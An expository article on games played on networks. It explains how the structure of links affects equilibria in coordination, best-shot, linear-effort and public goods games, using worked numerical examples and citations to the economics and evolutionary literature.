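# How network structure shapes cooperation and competition in games

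## What a game on a network is

A game on a network is a mathematical model of a group in which each member deals with only some of the others. Each player chooses an action and receives a payoff, a number for how well the player does, which depends on that action and on the actions of the players linked to him or her. Economists use such models for firms that sell in the same markets and for people who profit from each other's efforts, and biologists use them for cooperation among animals and microbes. Both study how the pattern of links affects behaviour. Jackson and Zenou (2012) point out in *Games on Networks* that influence can travel further than a single link, because a change by one player may lead a linked player to change, and then others linked to that player.

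Suppose twelve households are snowed in, six in each of two courtyards. In each courtyard, the middle house has a path to each of the other five, which have no paths among themselves. When a household clears the snow at its door, it and every house with a path to it can get out. A household gains 1 if it can get out, however many clearings make that possible, and loses 0.4 if it clears. Each household would therefore prefer that a neighbour clear, but would rather clear than stay snowed in. If the two middle houses clear and the other ten wait, no household can gain by changing its choice, and the total payoff is 12 − (2 × 0.4) = 11.2.

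Now someone opens a gate between the two middle houses. The cost of clearing and the value of getting out stay the same, but each middle house now benefits from the other's work, so one of them can stop. When it does, its five outer neighbours have to clear for themselves. Six households now clear instead of two, and the total falls to 9.6. Both middle houses can also wait while all ten outer houses clear, for a total of 8. These worse arrangements were already possible before the gate opened, but the gate ruled out the best one. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) gives this example without the snow, and adds that a gate from one middle house to an outer house of the other courtyard would have left the original arrangement in place. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) finds more generally that a new link gives more people access to a good but weakens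 their reasons to provide it, so a society can be better off with gaps in its network.

### Links, degree and shape

A network, or graph, is a set of players (nodes) and the links between pairs of them. Players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree, written k, is the number of neighbours they have. Clustering is how often two neighbours of the same player are also linked to each other. Four neighbours make six pairs, so if three of those pairs are linked, the clustering around that player is one half. Friendship networks tend to have high clustering.

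A few network shapes recur throughout the research because they are simple enough to reason about or exaggerate some feature of real networks. In the table, n is the number of players.

| Shape | Pattern of links | Degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Players in a row, each linked to the next | 2, but 1 at the ends | 0 |
| Ring | A line of four or more with its ends joined | 2 | 0 |
| Star | One hub linked to everyone else, no other links | n − 1 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 0 |
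| Square lattice | A grid, each player linked to the four nearest | 4 | 0 |
| Complete | Everyone linked to everyone | n − 1 | 1 |
| Complete bipartite | Two groups, with every link that crosses between them and none inside either | Size of the other group | 0 |
| Scale-free | Most players have few links, a few hubs very many | Very uneven | Depends on how it grew |

Each courtyard in the snow example is a star. Most evolutionary work uses the complete network as its baseline because it is equivalent to a population in which anyone may meet anyone, which Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, call well-mixed. Lattices vary, and the differences matter in simulations. On a triangular lattice, for example, each player has six neighbours and the clustering is 2/5. If each player on a ring is linked to the two nearest players on each side, the degree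 is 4 and the clustering is 1/2. Rewiring a few of those links at random gives a small-world network.

Scale-free networks usually come from a growth process. Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, start with two players and add 98 more one at a time. Each new player links to two existing players, favouring those with many links. The average degree is about 4, as on a square lattice, but the early players become hubs. Comparing networks with the same average degree lets a researcher separate the effect of unequal numbers of links from the effect of more links.

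### Best replies, complements and substitutes

A player's best reply is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which everybody is playing a best reply. Before the gate opens, two middle houses clearing and ten outer houses waiting is a Nash equilibrium, but afterwards it is not. In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) separately treat stable equilibria, which are those that best replies lead back to after a small disturbance.

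Most results in the field depend on whether a neighbour's action makes a player want to do more of the same or less. For games with two actions, low and high, *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) defines a game as one of strategic complements if a player's gain from choosing high instead of low never falls when a neighbour moves from low to high, and as one of strategic substitutes if that gain never rises. Software that has to be compatible with what colleagues use is a case of complements. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) gives heating a flat as an example of substitutes, because a household needs to heat its own flat less when the flats next door are warmer. In the textbook models, firms that compete by setting prices play a game of complements, because a rival's higher price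 makes a higher price more attractive, while firms that compete by choosing how much to produce play a game of substitutes.

On some networks, the difference between wanting to match neighbours and wanting to differ from them is only a matter of naming. In a bipartite network, players fall into two groups, with links only between the groups. If everyone wants to match their neighbours, swapping the names of the two actions for one group makes everyone want to differ from them. Neary proves that this renaming works on bipartite networks and no others. Every two-action game of substitutes on a bipartite network therefore has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Every other network contains a ring with an odd number of players, and a game of substitutes on it can lack such an equilibrium. For example, if each player's best reply on a ring of five is the opposite of what the player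 on the left does, actions would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with five players. Jackson and Zenou show that the snow game nevertheless has such an equilibrium on every network.

### The standard games

Most research on games played on networks uses one of four games. The table gives a player's payoff for cooperating, contributing or (in the coordination game) adopting standard B, and for not doing so.

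| Game | What the others do | Payoff if the player acts | Payoff if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b > c > 0) | The other player cooperates | b − c | b |
| | The other player defects | −c | 0 |
| Coordination game (example) | The other player adopts B | 3 | 0 |
| | The other player keeps A | 0 | 2 |
| Best-shot game (0 < c < 1) | At least one neighbour contributes | 1 − c | 1 |
| | No neighbour contributes | 1 − c | 0 |
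| Group public goods game (1 < r < G) | g of the other G − 1 members contribute | r(g + 1)c/G − c | rgc/G |

The donation game is the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Both do better if both cooperate, but each saves c by defecting, whatever the other does, as Hauert and McAvoy (2024) stress in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*. A player who plays once and picks the move with the highest payoff will therefore defect on a star, a ring or any other network. Links can affect cooperation in this game only if players copy others, play repeatedly and respond to the past, or care about something besides their own payoff.

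On a network, players usually choose one action and use it with every neighbour. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) averages the payoffs over neighbours, so a cooperator earns b times the share of neighbours who cooperate, minus c. Other models add the payoffs up, so a hub with a hundred cooperating neighbours earns much more than a player with two. Whether a model averages or adds payoffs can change the result.

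In the coordination game, players do best by matching their neighbours. With the payoffs in the table, a player should adopt B once more than 40 per cent of neighbours have done so, because at 40 per cent the two choices give equal payoffs (3 × 0.4 = 2 × 0.6). Bramoullé and Kranton's general formula gives this threshold for any payoffs of this type. If the two standards are equally good, the threshold is one half and players follow the majority of their neighbours. Galeotti and colleagues use another version, in which adopting costs c and brings a smaller amount α for each neighbour who adopts. The choice then depends on the number of adopting neighbours, not their share. If c is 1 and α is 0.4, a player needs three adopting neighbours, which is easy for a hub but impossible for a player with only two neighbours.

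The snow example was a best-shot game, in which one contributor in a neighbourhood is enough. Jackson and Zenou's illustration is a book that neighbours can easily lend each other. In equilibrium no two contributors are neighbours and everyone else has a contributor as a neighbour, so the contributors form what graph theorists call a maximal independent set. Biologists study a close two-player relative, the snowdrift game, in which both players receive b if at least one of them works. A lone worker loses c, while two workers lose c/2 each. Because b is larger than c, a player does better by working if the other will not.

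In the group public goods game, each of G players may contribute c to a pool, which grows by a factor r and is shared equally among all G. With five players, r = 3 and c = 1, a contribution becomes 3 for the group, of which 0.6 returns to the contributor. If all five contribute, each earns 2. If one holds back, that player earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. On a network, every player typically hosts one such group, made up of the player and all their neighbours, so a player of degree k takes part in k + 1 groups. Two players who share a neighbour are therefore in the same group even when they have no link to each other, which makes this game an exception to the rule that payoffs depend only on neighbours. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, describe this shared membership as adding effective links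 to the network. In their simulations, it removed differences between lattices that mattered a good deal in games between pairs.

### Two models with one name

Economists and evolutionary theorists usually mean different things by "public goods games" on networks. Economists mean the local public good game, in which a player's effort directly benefits that player and the neighbours, with no pool and no factor r. In Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 model, players can choose any amount of effort, and each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before. The best-shot game is the all-or-nothing version of this game, and computer scientists also call it a public goods game. For example, *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) is about players who need just one neighbour to provide the good and offer to share it. Wang and Su use almost the same words in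 their title but mean the game with the pool.

In the local game, a player whose neighbours contribute nothing wants to contribute, so every equilibrium includes some contribution. In a single group game with r below G, nobody wants to contribute, whatever the others do. A finding that "public goods games support cooperation on star networks" may therefore be close to trivial in the literature on local games but surprising in the literature on group games.

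How much the two games differ depends on what we assume about returns. The standard group game multiplies every contribution by the same factor r. Hauert and McAvoy argue that proportional returns are probably the exception in nature, and they let r depend on how many people contribute. If r starts above the group size and falls far enough as contributors join, the first contributors gain by contributing and later ones lose. Some players then contribute and others free ride, much as in the local game.

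### Players who calculate and players who copy

To predict what happens in a game, a researcher must specify both the payoffs and how players choose their actions. There are two main traditions. In one, players know the payoffs, observe or anticipate what their neighbours do, and play a best reply, so the prediction is a Nash equilibrium. Galeotti and colleagues require less knowledge, letting players know only their own degree, as someone deciding on a vaccination may know roughly how many people they will meet but not who. In the other tradition, players copy neighbours who have done well. Biologists interpret this copying as reproduction, with successful types leaving more offspring. Nowak and colleagues note that the same mathematics describes social learning.

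A ring of ten players shows how much calculating a best reply can differ from copying successful neighbours. Each player plays the donation game with both neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1, and adds up the payoffs. Three players in a row cooperate and the other seven defect. The middle cooperator earns 6 − 2 = 4, the other two cooperators earn 1 each, the defectors next to them earn 3 each, and the remaining defectors earn nothing. If players calculate their best reply, a cooperator at the end of the row will defect, because that raises its payoff from 1 to 3. If players instead copy whoever earned most among themselves and their two neighbours, the same cooperator will keep cooperating, because the middle cooperator earned 4 and the neighbouring defector only 3. That defector earned more than either of its neighbours, so it keeps defecting, and the row of three survives indefinitely. With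 b = 1.5, the middle cooperator would earn 1 and the adjacent defectors 1.5, so the cooperators at the ends would switch to defecting and the middle one would follow.

So copying can sustain cooperation where calculation ends it, but in the best-shot game calculation sustains contributions and copying ends them. Cimini (2014), in *Evolutionary network games*, analysed both kinds of behaviour mathematically. His copiers pick a neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, switch to the neighbour's action with a probability that grows with the difference. In the best-shot game, this leaves no contributors unless everyone contributed at the start. That outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since any player would gain by contributing. Cimini's equations make the strong simplification that each player faces an average of the whole population, but this result holds without it. A free rider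 next to a contributor earns 1 and the contributor earns 1 − c, so contributors copy free riders and never the other way round. Players who calculate do reach Nash equilibria in Cimini's analysis, with a definite share of contributors. In the coordination game, copying and calculation lead to mostly similar outcomes, because copying also leads to an equilibrium, with everyone on the same action. Which action they settle on depends on the payoffs and on how many players began with it.

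Theory can show what must follow from stated assumptions about payoffs and behaviour. Simulation can show what such assumptions produce on networks too irregular for a proof, but only for the cases somebody has run. Experiments can show what people do when a researcher sets the payoffs and the links. Field data can show whether the same patterns appear where no researcher has set either, but it is hard to separate the effect of a link from people's reasons for forming it.

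## Equilibrium when effort depends on neighbours' effort

Clearing the snow or leaving it is a yes-or-no choice, but students choose how many hours to study and firms choose how much to produce. Economists usually model such choices with a best reply that is linear in the neighbours' efforts:

x_i = x0 − δ × (sum of the efforts of i's neighbours)

Here x_i is player i's effort, x0 is the effort a player would choose without neighbours, and δ measures how strongly neighbours' efforts affect a player's own. If δ is negative, efforts are strategic complements. With δ = −0.3, for example, a student whose friend studies an hour more wants to study 18 minutes more. If δ is positive, efforts are strategic substitutes. If the formula gives a negative number, the player chooses zero effort.

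The rule comes from the payoff x0·x_i − ½x_i² − δ·x_i × (sum of neighbours' efforts). This payoff rises with effort at the rate x0 − x_i − δ × (sum), so the player adds effort until that rate reaches zero. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, obtain the same rule from the textbook model of firms that compete by choosing quantities. In that model, linked firms sell competing products, and x0 is the quantity a firm would sell as a monopolist.

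Players in such a game rarely choose the efforts that would be best for the group. Two linked students with x0 = 1 and δ = −0.3 each choose an effort of 1/0.7, about 1.43, and get a payoff of 1.02. If both chose 2.5, each would get 1.25, but each would then gain by working less. Two competing firms with δ = 0.3 each produce 0.77 and earn 0.296. If both produced only 0.625, each would earn 0.313, but each would then gain by producing more. Cooperation therefore means that the students work harder and the firms collude to produce less.

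### Counting paths

Bramoullé and Kranton illustrate the effect of position with five players in a row, each with x0 = 1. With δ = −0.3, an end player chooses 1 + 0.3 times its only neighbour's effort, and each of the others chooses 1 + 0.3 times the sum of its two neighbours' efforts. The equilibrium efforts are 1.66 at the ends, 2.19 next to the ends and 2.32 in the middle. With δ = +0.3 they are 0.84, 0.55 and 0.67, so the end players now exert the most effort and the middle player ranks second.

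Matrix algebra solves the same problem for any network. Let G be a square table with a 1 in row i and column j if players i and j are neighbours, and a 0 otherwise. If every player is active, the best replies together read (I + δG)x = x0·**1**, where x lists the efforts, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The solution is x = x0(I + δG)⁻¹**1**, and if δ is small enough we can write it as a sum:

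x = x0(**1** − δG**1** + δ²G²**1** − δ³G³**1** + …)

The term G**1** gives each player's number of neighbours, G²**1** the number of two-step paths that start at each player, and so on. A path may double back over the link it has just used. Each extra step multiplies a path's weight by the size of δ, so long paths count for little. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed a sum of this kind in 1987 as a measure of how central a person is. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, proved that equilibrium effort under complements is proportional to this Bonacich centrality. They also showed that effort remains proportional to centrality when everyone's effort slightly discourages everyone else's, as when criminals learn from their friends but compete with all other criminals for victims.

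The path counts explain why the ranking on the line changes. The middle player has two paths of length one, four of length two and six of length three. The players next to the ends have two, three and six, and the end players have one, two and three. Under complements every path adds effort, so the end players come last, and the middle player comes first because of the extra two-step path. Under substitutes, paths of odd length reduce effort and paths of even length raise it. The end players' effort falls least because they have only one neighbour. The other three players each have two neighbours, which reduce their effort equally, but the middle player's effort rises more from two-step paths, because effort by a neighbour's neighbour lowers the neighbour's effort.

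If the five players are firms, each firm's profit is proportional to the square of its output. The middle firm has as many rivals as the firms on either side of it, but earns about 50 per cent more because each of its rivals also competes with a firm at the end of the line. A cost cut for one of the end firms alternately raises and lowers output along the line. If the cut raises that firm's x0 by a small amount, its output rises by 1.11 times that amount, the second firm's falls by 0.37 times, the middle firm's rises by 0.12 times, the fourth firm's falls by 0.04 times, and the last firm's rises by 0.01 times.

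Joining the ends of the line to make a ring adds a link, which raises total effort from 10.0 to 12.5 under complements but lowers it from 3.44 to 3.13 under substitutes. Ballester and colleagues prove that, in general, adding links raises total effort under complements. For substitutes, Bramoullé and colleagues show that adding links cannot raise the highest total effort possible in equilibrium.

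### The key player

Suppose a planner can remove one player and wants to reduce total effort as much as possible, as a police force might with crime. Ballester and colleagues call the best target the key player. Removing a player eliminates that player's effort and the encouragement others drew from it. The table shows the result of each removal on the five-player line, where total effort is initially 10.0 under complements and 3.44 under substitutes.

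| Player removed | Own effort, δ = −0.3 | Total after removal | Own effort, δ = +0.3 | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1.66 | 7.54 | 0.84 | 2.81 |
| Next to the end | 2.19 | 6.12 | 0.55 | 3.20 |
| Middle | 2.32 | 5.71 | 0.67 | 3.08 |

Under complements, the middle player is the key player. Removing that player loses 4.3 units, of which 2.3 are the player's own and 2.0 come from the other four, who are left in two separate pairs. Under substitutes, the remaining players make up part of the effort lost when someone leaves. Removing the firm next to the end, which produced 0.55, reduces total output by only 0.24.

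Ballester and colleagues give a formula that avoids trying each removal in turn. A player's intercentrality is the square of the player's Bonacich centrality divided by the weighted number of paths that start and finish at that player. It equals the total weight of all paths that pass through the player, which are the paths that removing the player destroys. For the middle player in the line, it is 2.32² / 1.25, or 4.3.

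The most active player need not be the key player. In an example with eleven players, one player connects two groups of five. The members of each group are all linked to each other, and the connecting player is linked to two members of each group. With δ = −0.2 and x0 = 1, the connecting player's effort is 8.33, and the effort of each of the four players linked to it is 9.17. Removing the connecting player lowers total effort from 91.7 to 50.0, while removing one of those four lowers it to 51.3. With δ = −0.1, longer paths matter less, and removing one of the four lowers total effort more than removing the connecting player.

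A planner who can remove two players also can't simply remove the key player and then look for the next. In the same network with δ = −0.2, that procedure leaves a total effort of 35, while keeping the connector and removing one of its contacts from each group leaves about 24. These calculations all assume that the remaining players form no new links, but a gang or a firm that has lost a contact may well look for another.

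### The largest and the lowest eigenvalue

On the five-player line, effort under complements grows without limit as δ approaches −0.577. Beyond that point there is no equilibrium, because players' encouragement of one another returns to them amplified. The limit on the size of δ is 1 divided by the network's largest eigenvalue. If each player is given a number and adds up the neighbours' numbers, then for certain patterns of numbers, called eigenvectors, every player's sum is their own number multiplied by the same constant, the eigenvalue. The line's largest eigenvalue is √3, about 1.73, so an equilibrium exists under complements if the size of δ is below 1/1.73 = 0.577. If all players have k neighbours, the largest eigenvalue is k and the limit is 1/k.

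In practice, effort has a ceiling, since nobody can study for more than 24 hours a day. Bramoullé and Kranton note that an equilibrium always exists when there is a ceiling. A player at the ceiling no longer responds to further encouragement, and so stops passing it on to others.

Substitutes do not explode, because nobody ever wants to do more than x0. Instead, a small difference between neighbours can feed on itself until some players do everything and others nothing. Bramoullé and colleagues found the point at which this happens with a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes effort. For this game it is:

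φ = sum over players of (x0·x_i − ½x_i²) − δ × sum over links of x_i·x_j

Each player behaves as if trying to raise φ. At an equilibrium, no player can raise φ by changing only their own effort. The equilibrium is stable if any small change in efforts lowers φ, even when several players change at once.

Two six-player networks, in which each player has three links, illustrate this. The complete bipartite network has two sides of three players, with each player linked to everyone on the other side. The prism consists of two triangles, with each corner of one linked to the matching corner of the other. In both networks, everyone choosing x0/(1 + 3δ) is an equilibrium. If each player on one side of the bipartite network raises effort by a small amount t and each player on the other side lowers it by t, the squared terms lower φ by ½t² per player, or 3t² in total. Each of the nine links joins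 a player who raised effort to one who lowered it, so the product of their efforts falls by t² and φ rises by δt² per link. The total change is (9δ − 3)t², which is positive when δ exceeds 1/3, so above that value the equal-effort equilibrium of the bipartite network is unstable.

In the prism, players cannot all move opposite to their neighbours, because when two corners of a triangle move in opposite directions, the third cannot oppose both. The most damaging disturbance moves four players who form a square alternately up and down by t. This loses 2t² and gains 4δt², so equal effort is stable up to δ = 1/2. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 for the bipartite network and −2 for the prism, and the limit is 1 divided by its absolute value. Under complements, the most damaging disturbance moves everyone the same way, so the limit depends on the largest eigenvalue. This is 3 in both networks, so both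 have a limit of 1/3.

Suppose the six players are identical firms, with δ = 0.4 and x0 = 1. In the prism, each firm can keep producing 0.45. In the bipartite network, the firms on one side produce 1 each, as monopolists would, while those on the other side shut down. The two sides have the same costs, products and number of rivals, so which side survives depends only on the first small disturbance.

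"Stable" here means stable when players adjust gradually. If all six players jumped to a best reply at once, equal effort would be unstable above δ = 1/3 in the prism too, because they would cut back together and then expand together, by ever larger amounts. Parise and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Analysis and Interventions in Large Network Games*, note more generally that conditions that ensure convergence under gradual adjustment may not ensure it when players move in discrete steps.

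The lowest eigenvalue is most negative when the players nearly split into two sides, with many links between the sides and few within them. The complete network is at the other extreme, with a lowest eigenvalue of −1, so under substitutes it has a single equilibrium for every δ below 1, however many players there are. Under complements, effort grows without bound more readily on the complete network than on any other network of the same size. With six players, this happens once δ falls to −0.2.

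Bramoullé and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium as long as δ is below the limit set by the lowest eigenvalue. Above the limit, some networks, such as a star of four players, still have a single equilibrium, but many have several. A random network of 20 players had one equilibrium at δ = 0.15, three at δ = 0.35 (two of them stable) and 31 at δ = 0.55 (seven of them stable). Every stable equilibrium above the limit includes at least one player who makes no effort. The link between effort and Bonacich centrality therefore holds for the whole network only when δ is small. When some players are inactive, it holds only among the active players. At δ = 1, a neighbour's effort is as good as one's own, and the game becomes the local public good game.

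### Where to spend a budget

A planner may prefer to change people's incentives instead of removing anyone. In *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017), a planner can raise or lower each player's x0 before the game begins. The cost, which is the sum of the squared changes, must stay within a budget. The planner tries to maximize the sum of payoffs, which with the payoff above is half the sum of the squared efforts.

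Eigenvectors simplify the planner's problem. If the planner changes the players' x0 in proportion to an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, equilibrium efforts change in the same proportions, multiplied by 1/(1 + δλ). Any change in x0 is a combination of such changes, so the planner can look for the one with the largest multiplier. Under complements, this is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which changes every player's x0 in the same direction and central players' the most. Under substitutes, it is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue, which encourages some players and discourages their neighbours. Encouraging two rivals at once would waste money, because each one's extra effort would reduce the other's.

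On the five-player line, the best pattern is proportional to 1, 1.73, 2, 1.73, 1 for complements and 1, −1.73, 2, −1.73, 1 for substitutes. When δ has size 0.3, the network roughly doubles the effect of each pattern. Suppose the budget is 0.25. Under complements, an equal subsidy for everyone raises the sum of payoffs from 10.2 to 15.3 and the targeted plan raises it to 15.4, so knowing the network barely helps. Under substitutes, an equal subsidy raises the sum from 1.22 to 1.83 and the targeted plan raises it to 2.10, a gain 44 per cent larger than the equal subsidy's. But the targeted plan nearly shuts down the two firms next to the ends, cutting each one's output from 0.55 to 0.03. The sum includes only the players' payoffs, so a planner who also cared about the firms' customers might reject the plan.

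The best plan generally depends on everyone's starting incentives as well as on the network. Galeotti and colleagues prove that starting incentives matter less as the budget grows, until following a single eigenvector is almost optimal. The closer the extreme eigenvalue is to the next one, the larger the budget must be. A network with two similar and nearly separate communities has two almost equal largest eigenvalues, so under complements a planner would need a very large budget before one pattern was clearly best.

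### Very large networks

Nobody has a complete map of who influences whom in a city or on a large online platform, so *Graphon games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2018) assumes instead that the planner knows how links form. A graphon is a function that gives the probability of a link between players of any two types. In one example, students are split into two groups, one with a quarter of the population and the other with three quarters. Two students become friends with probability 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0.1 if they are in different groups.

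With 16 students, efforts vary a good deal from one network drawn from this process to the next. With 250, everyone in the same group makes nearly the same effort, and students in the larger group work harder. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that equilibria on sampled networks approach the equilibrium of a game with infinitely many players, which one can calculate from the graphon alone. This equilibrium is again unique if the largest eigenvalue is small enough. They assume that each player responds to neighbours' total effort divided by the size of the population, because otherwise the effect of neighbours would grow without limit as the population grew.

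The planner can then work out the best plan for the graphon and apply it to a real network without seeing any of its links. Under the paper's conditions, the loss compared with a plan based on the exact network shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In the example, the plan needs one subsidy per group rather than one per student. The same equilibrium is also approximately right for players who know only the graphon and not the network.

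These proofs mainly concern dense networks, in which the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population. Parise and Ozdaglar's 2021 review extends most of the results to sparser networks, provided that the number of neighbours still grows with population. People do not gain many more friends when they move from a town to a city, so social networks may not meet even this weaker condition. Knowing the graphon is also a strong assumption. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) instead assumes that a planner sees one network and has to estimate the process that generated it.

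### What the linear model leaves out

Players' responses to their neighbours' effort need not be linear. In a race, a rival's extra effort may spur a competitor on at first but discourage them once the rival is far ahead, so the same two players' efforts are complements at one level and substitutes at another. Parise and Ozdaglar's review shows that a unique equilibrium still exists in such games if the steepest response, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The looser limit based on the lowest eigenvalue still applies in some cases, such as when efforts are always substitutes and each player makes a single choice. Ballester and colleagues add that Bonacich centrality still approximates effort near an equilibrium in which everyone is active, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. The approximation is not reliable for large changes, such as the removal of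 a hub.

The model also assumes that everyone moves once and at the same time. The two students would both be better off with an effort of 2.5, but they cannot get there because neither can respond to the other's past effort. Recent theory has begun to relax this assumption. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) studies how a planner can intervene when very many players act over time and chance affects the outcome.

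## Who pays for a good that neighbours share

When a farmer tries out a new seed, the farmers next door can see the result without paying for the trial. The more trials they have already seen, the less another one is worth to them. Bramoullé and Kranton built their 2007 model for goods of this kind. Player i chooses an amount e_i of the good, which cannot be negative, and receives

b(e_i + sum of the neighbours' amounts) − c·e_i

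Here c is the cost of a unit and b is the benefit from the total that the player and the neighbours provide. The function b is increasing and concave, so each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. At some amount e*, the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, so b′(e*) = c. A player who receives less than e* from neighbours provides the difference, and a player who receives e* or more provides nothing. This is the linear best reply with x0 = e* and δ = 1. The numerical examples below use b(x) = 2√x and c = 1, so e* = 1.

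### Givers and free riders

A profile is specialised if every player gives either e* or nothing. Bramoullé and Kranton proved that a specialised profile is an equilibrium exactly when the givers form a maximal independent set. This means that no two givers are neighbours and every free rider has at least one giver as a neighbour, as in the snow example.

In equilibrium, no two givers can be neighbours, because each would receive e* from the other and would rather stop giving. Every free rider must also have a giver as a neighbour, because otherwise they would receive nothing and would rather give e*. These two conditions are also sufficient. A giver with no giving neighbours receives nothing and does best to give e*, while a free rider next to a giver receives at least e* and does best to give nothing.

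Every network has such a set. You can build one by making any player a giver, crossing out that player's neighbours, and repeating this with the remaining players until nobody is left. Because the procedure can start anywhere, every player is a giver in some equilibrium, and every player with a neighbour is a free rider in another. Bramoullé and Kranton add in their survey that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players. Best replies alone therefore do little to determine who gives, and even finding the best equilibrium can be very hard on a large network.

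### A star with three leaves

A star with three leaves has only two equilibria, one where the centre gives and one where all three leaves do. If the centre gave some amount y between 0 and 1, each leaf would add 1 − y, and the centre would then have y + 3(1 − y), which is more than the 1 it wants.

| | Centre gives | Leaves give |
|---|---|---|
| Centre's payoff | 1 | 3.46 |
| Each leaf's payoff | 2 | 1 |
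| Total provision | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of payoffs | 7 | 6.46 |

The sum of payoffs is higher when the centre gives, for any concave b. If the leaves give instead, the group provides two more units, but only the centre ends up with more of the good. The centre values each unit beyond e* at less than its cost c, so the extra units lower the sum.

Best replies nevertheless lead away from the better equilibrium after a small change. If the centre gives 0.99 instead of 1, each leaf adds 0.01 to make up the difference, so the centre receives 0.03 and cuts its own contribution to 0.97. The leaves then give 0.03 each, and the centre cuts back to 0.91. The centre's shortfall triples each round until the centre gives nothing and the leaves give 1 each. Play returns to this other equilibrium after a small change. If one leaf gives 0.9 instead of 1, the centre still receives 2.9, far more than it wants, so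 it continues to give nothing and the leaf goes back to 1.

Bramoullé and Kranton show that, in general, an equilibrium is stable when every free rider has at least two givers as neighbours. A free rider with one giver receives exactly e* and starts contributing as soon as the giver gives less, which gives the giver a reason to cut back further. A free rider with two givers receives 2e* and does not respond to small changes in what they give.

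### Stable sets of equilibria

By this condition, many networks have no stable equilibrium. The simplest case is two linked players, one giving 1 and the other nothing. If the giver drops to 0.99, the other adds 0.01, and neither wants to change again. Any split that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, so play does not return to the original split, though the new one is no worse.

Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, asked whether play returns to a connected set of equilibria rather than to a single point. They found that at least 99.5 per cent of the 11.7 million different connected networks of ten players have such a set.

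Their test for stability looks at each giver's dependants, the free riders who have no other giver as a neighbour. Suppose the giver cuts its contribution by 0.01. If its dependants are all linked to one another, they add 0.01 between them, and the giver has no reason to cut further. If two of them are not linked, each adds 0.01, so the giver receives 0.02 and the unravelling seen in the star begins. A connected set of equilibria is stable if it includes at least one specialised equilibrium and every specialised equilibrium in it passes this test.

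Every network therefore has a stable set. An independent set with as many givers as possible is stable, because if a giver had two dependants who were not linked, replacing the giver with those two would produce a larger independent set. But stability often doesn't give a single prediction. About a third of the ten-player networks have two or more stable sets, and a few have six.

Total provision is the same at every equilibrium in a connected set, so for two linked players the model predicts how much they provide together but not how they split it. This follows from the potential function, which equals half the total provision at any equilibrium of this game. Bervoets and Faure show that best replies always increase the potential. When a disturbance upsets an equilibrium, play therefore settles at one with more provision. In the star, this lowers the sum of payoffs, because the extra givers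 have only one neighbour each. On a ring of six players, it raises the sum from 10, with two givers opposite each other, to 11.5, with three givers in alternate places. Only the alternating pattern is stable.

These results, like the stability results for the linear model, assume that players adjust gradually or take turns. They can fail if everyone switches to a best reply at once.

### When a new link does harm

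The effect of a new link on a specialised equilibrium depends on whom it joins. A link between two free riders changes nothing. A link between a giver and a free rider benefits the free rider and gives nobody a reason to change. A link between two givers destroys the equilibrium, because each now has a reason to stop giving.

The effect on total payoffs depends on how many players relied on the giver who stops. If two identical stars each have a giving centre and the centres become linked, then in the best equilibrium that remains, one centre keeps giving, the other stops, and the leaves of the centre that stopped give for themselves. That centre now receives from its own leaves and from the other centre, which can make up for the extra cost of giving. The sum of payoffs rises from 10 to 10.5 with two leaves in each star, stays at 14 with three, and falls from 18 to 17.5 with four. In the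 snow example the loss was larger relative to the cost of clearing, because a second cleared path was worth nothing to anyone.

The two centres give only in an unstable equilibrium. In the stable one, the leaves give, so linking the centres joins two free riders and does no harm. But a new link can also destroy a good equilibrium that is stable. In one network of five players, two are hubs, each linked to the other three players but not to each other. If the hubs give, each of the other three is linked to two givers, and the sum of payoffs is 10.5. Once the hubs are linked, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which the other three players give, and the sum is 9.9.

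Benefits often flow one way, as when a town cleans its waste water and the towns downstream gain. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to such cases. If benefits run one way around a loop of three players, no specialised equilibrium exists. If one player gives, the next free rides, so the third gives, and the first then stops. In the only equilibrium, everyone gives half of e*. One-way networks without such loops have exactly one specialised equilibrium. Huang and colleagues also prove that making a one-way link mutual never destroys a specialised equilibrium. Givers in such an equilibrium have no links to each other in either direction, so a mutual link can only give free riders more of the good. The harm in Bramoullé and Kranton's model therefore comes from linking players who had no connection before.

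### Imperfect substitutes and limited budgets

A farmer may learn less from a neighbour's trial plot than from a trial on their own soil. If each unit from a neighbour is worth only δ units of one's own, with δ below 1, a free rider needs at least 1/δ neighbours who give. A leaf has only one neighbour, so it always gives something. In the three-leaf star, this removes the better equilibrium, in which only the centre gives, even at δ = 0.99. The leaves add to the centre's provision, the centre cuts back, and for every δ from 1/3 up to but not including 1, the only equilibrium has the leaves giving and the centre free riding. More generally, Bramoullé and Kranton prove that when δ is below 1 and every neighbour of one player is also a neighbour of a second, the second player never gives more than the first.

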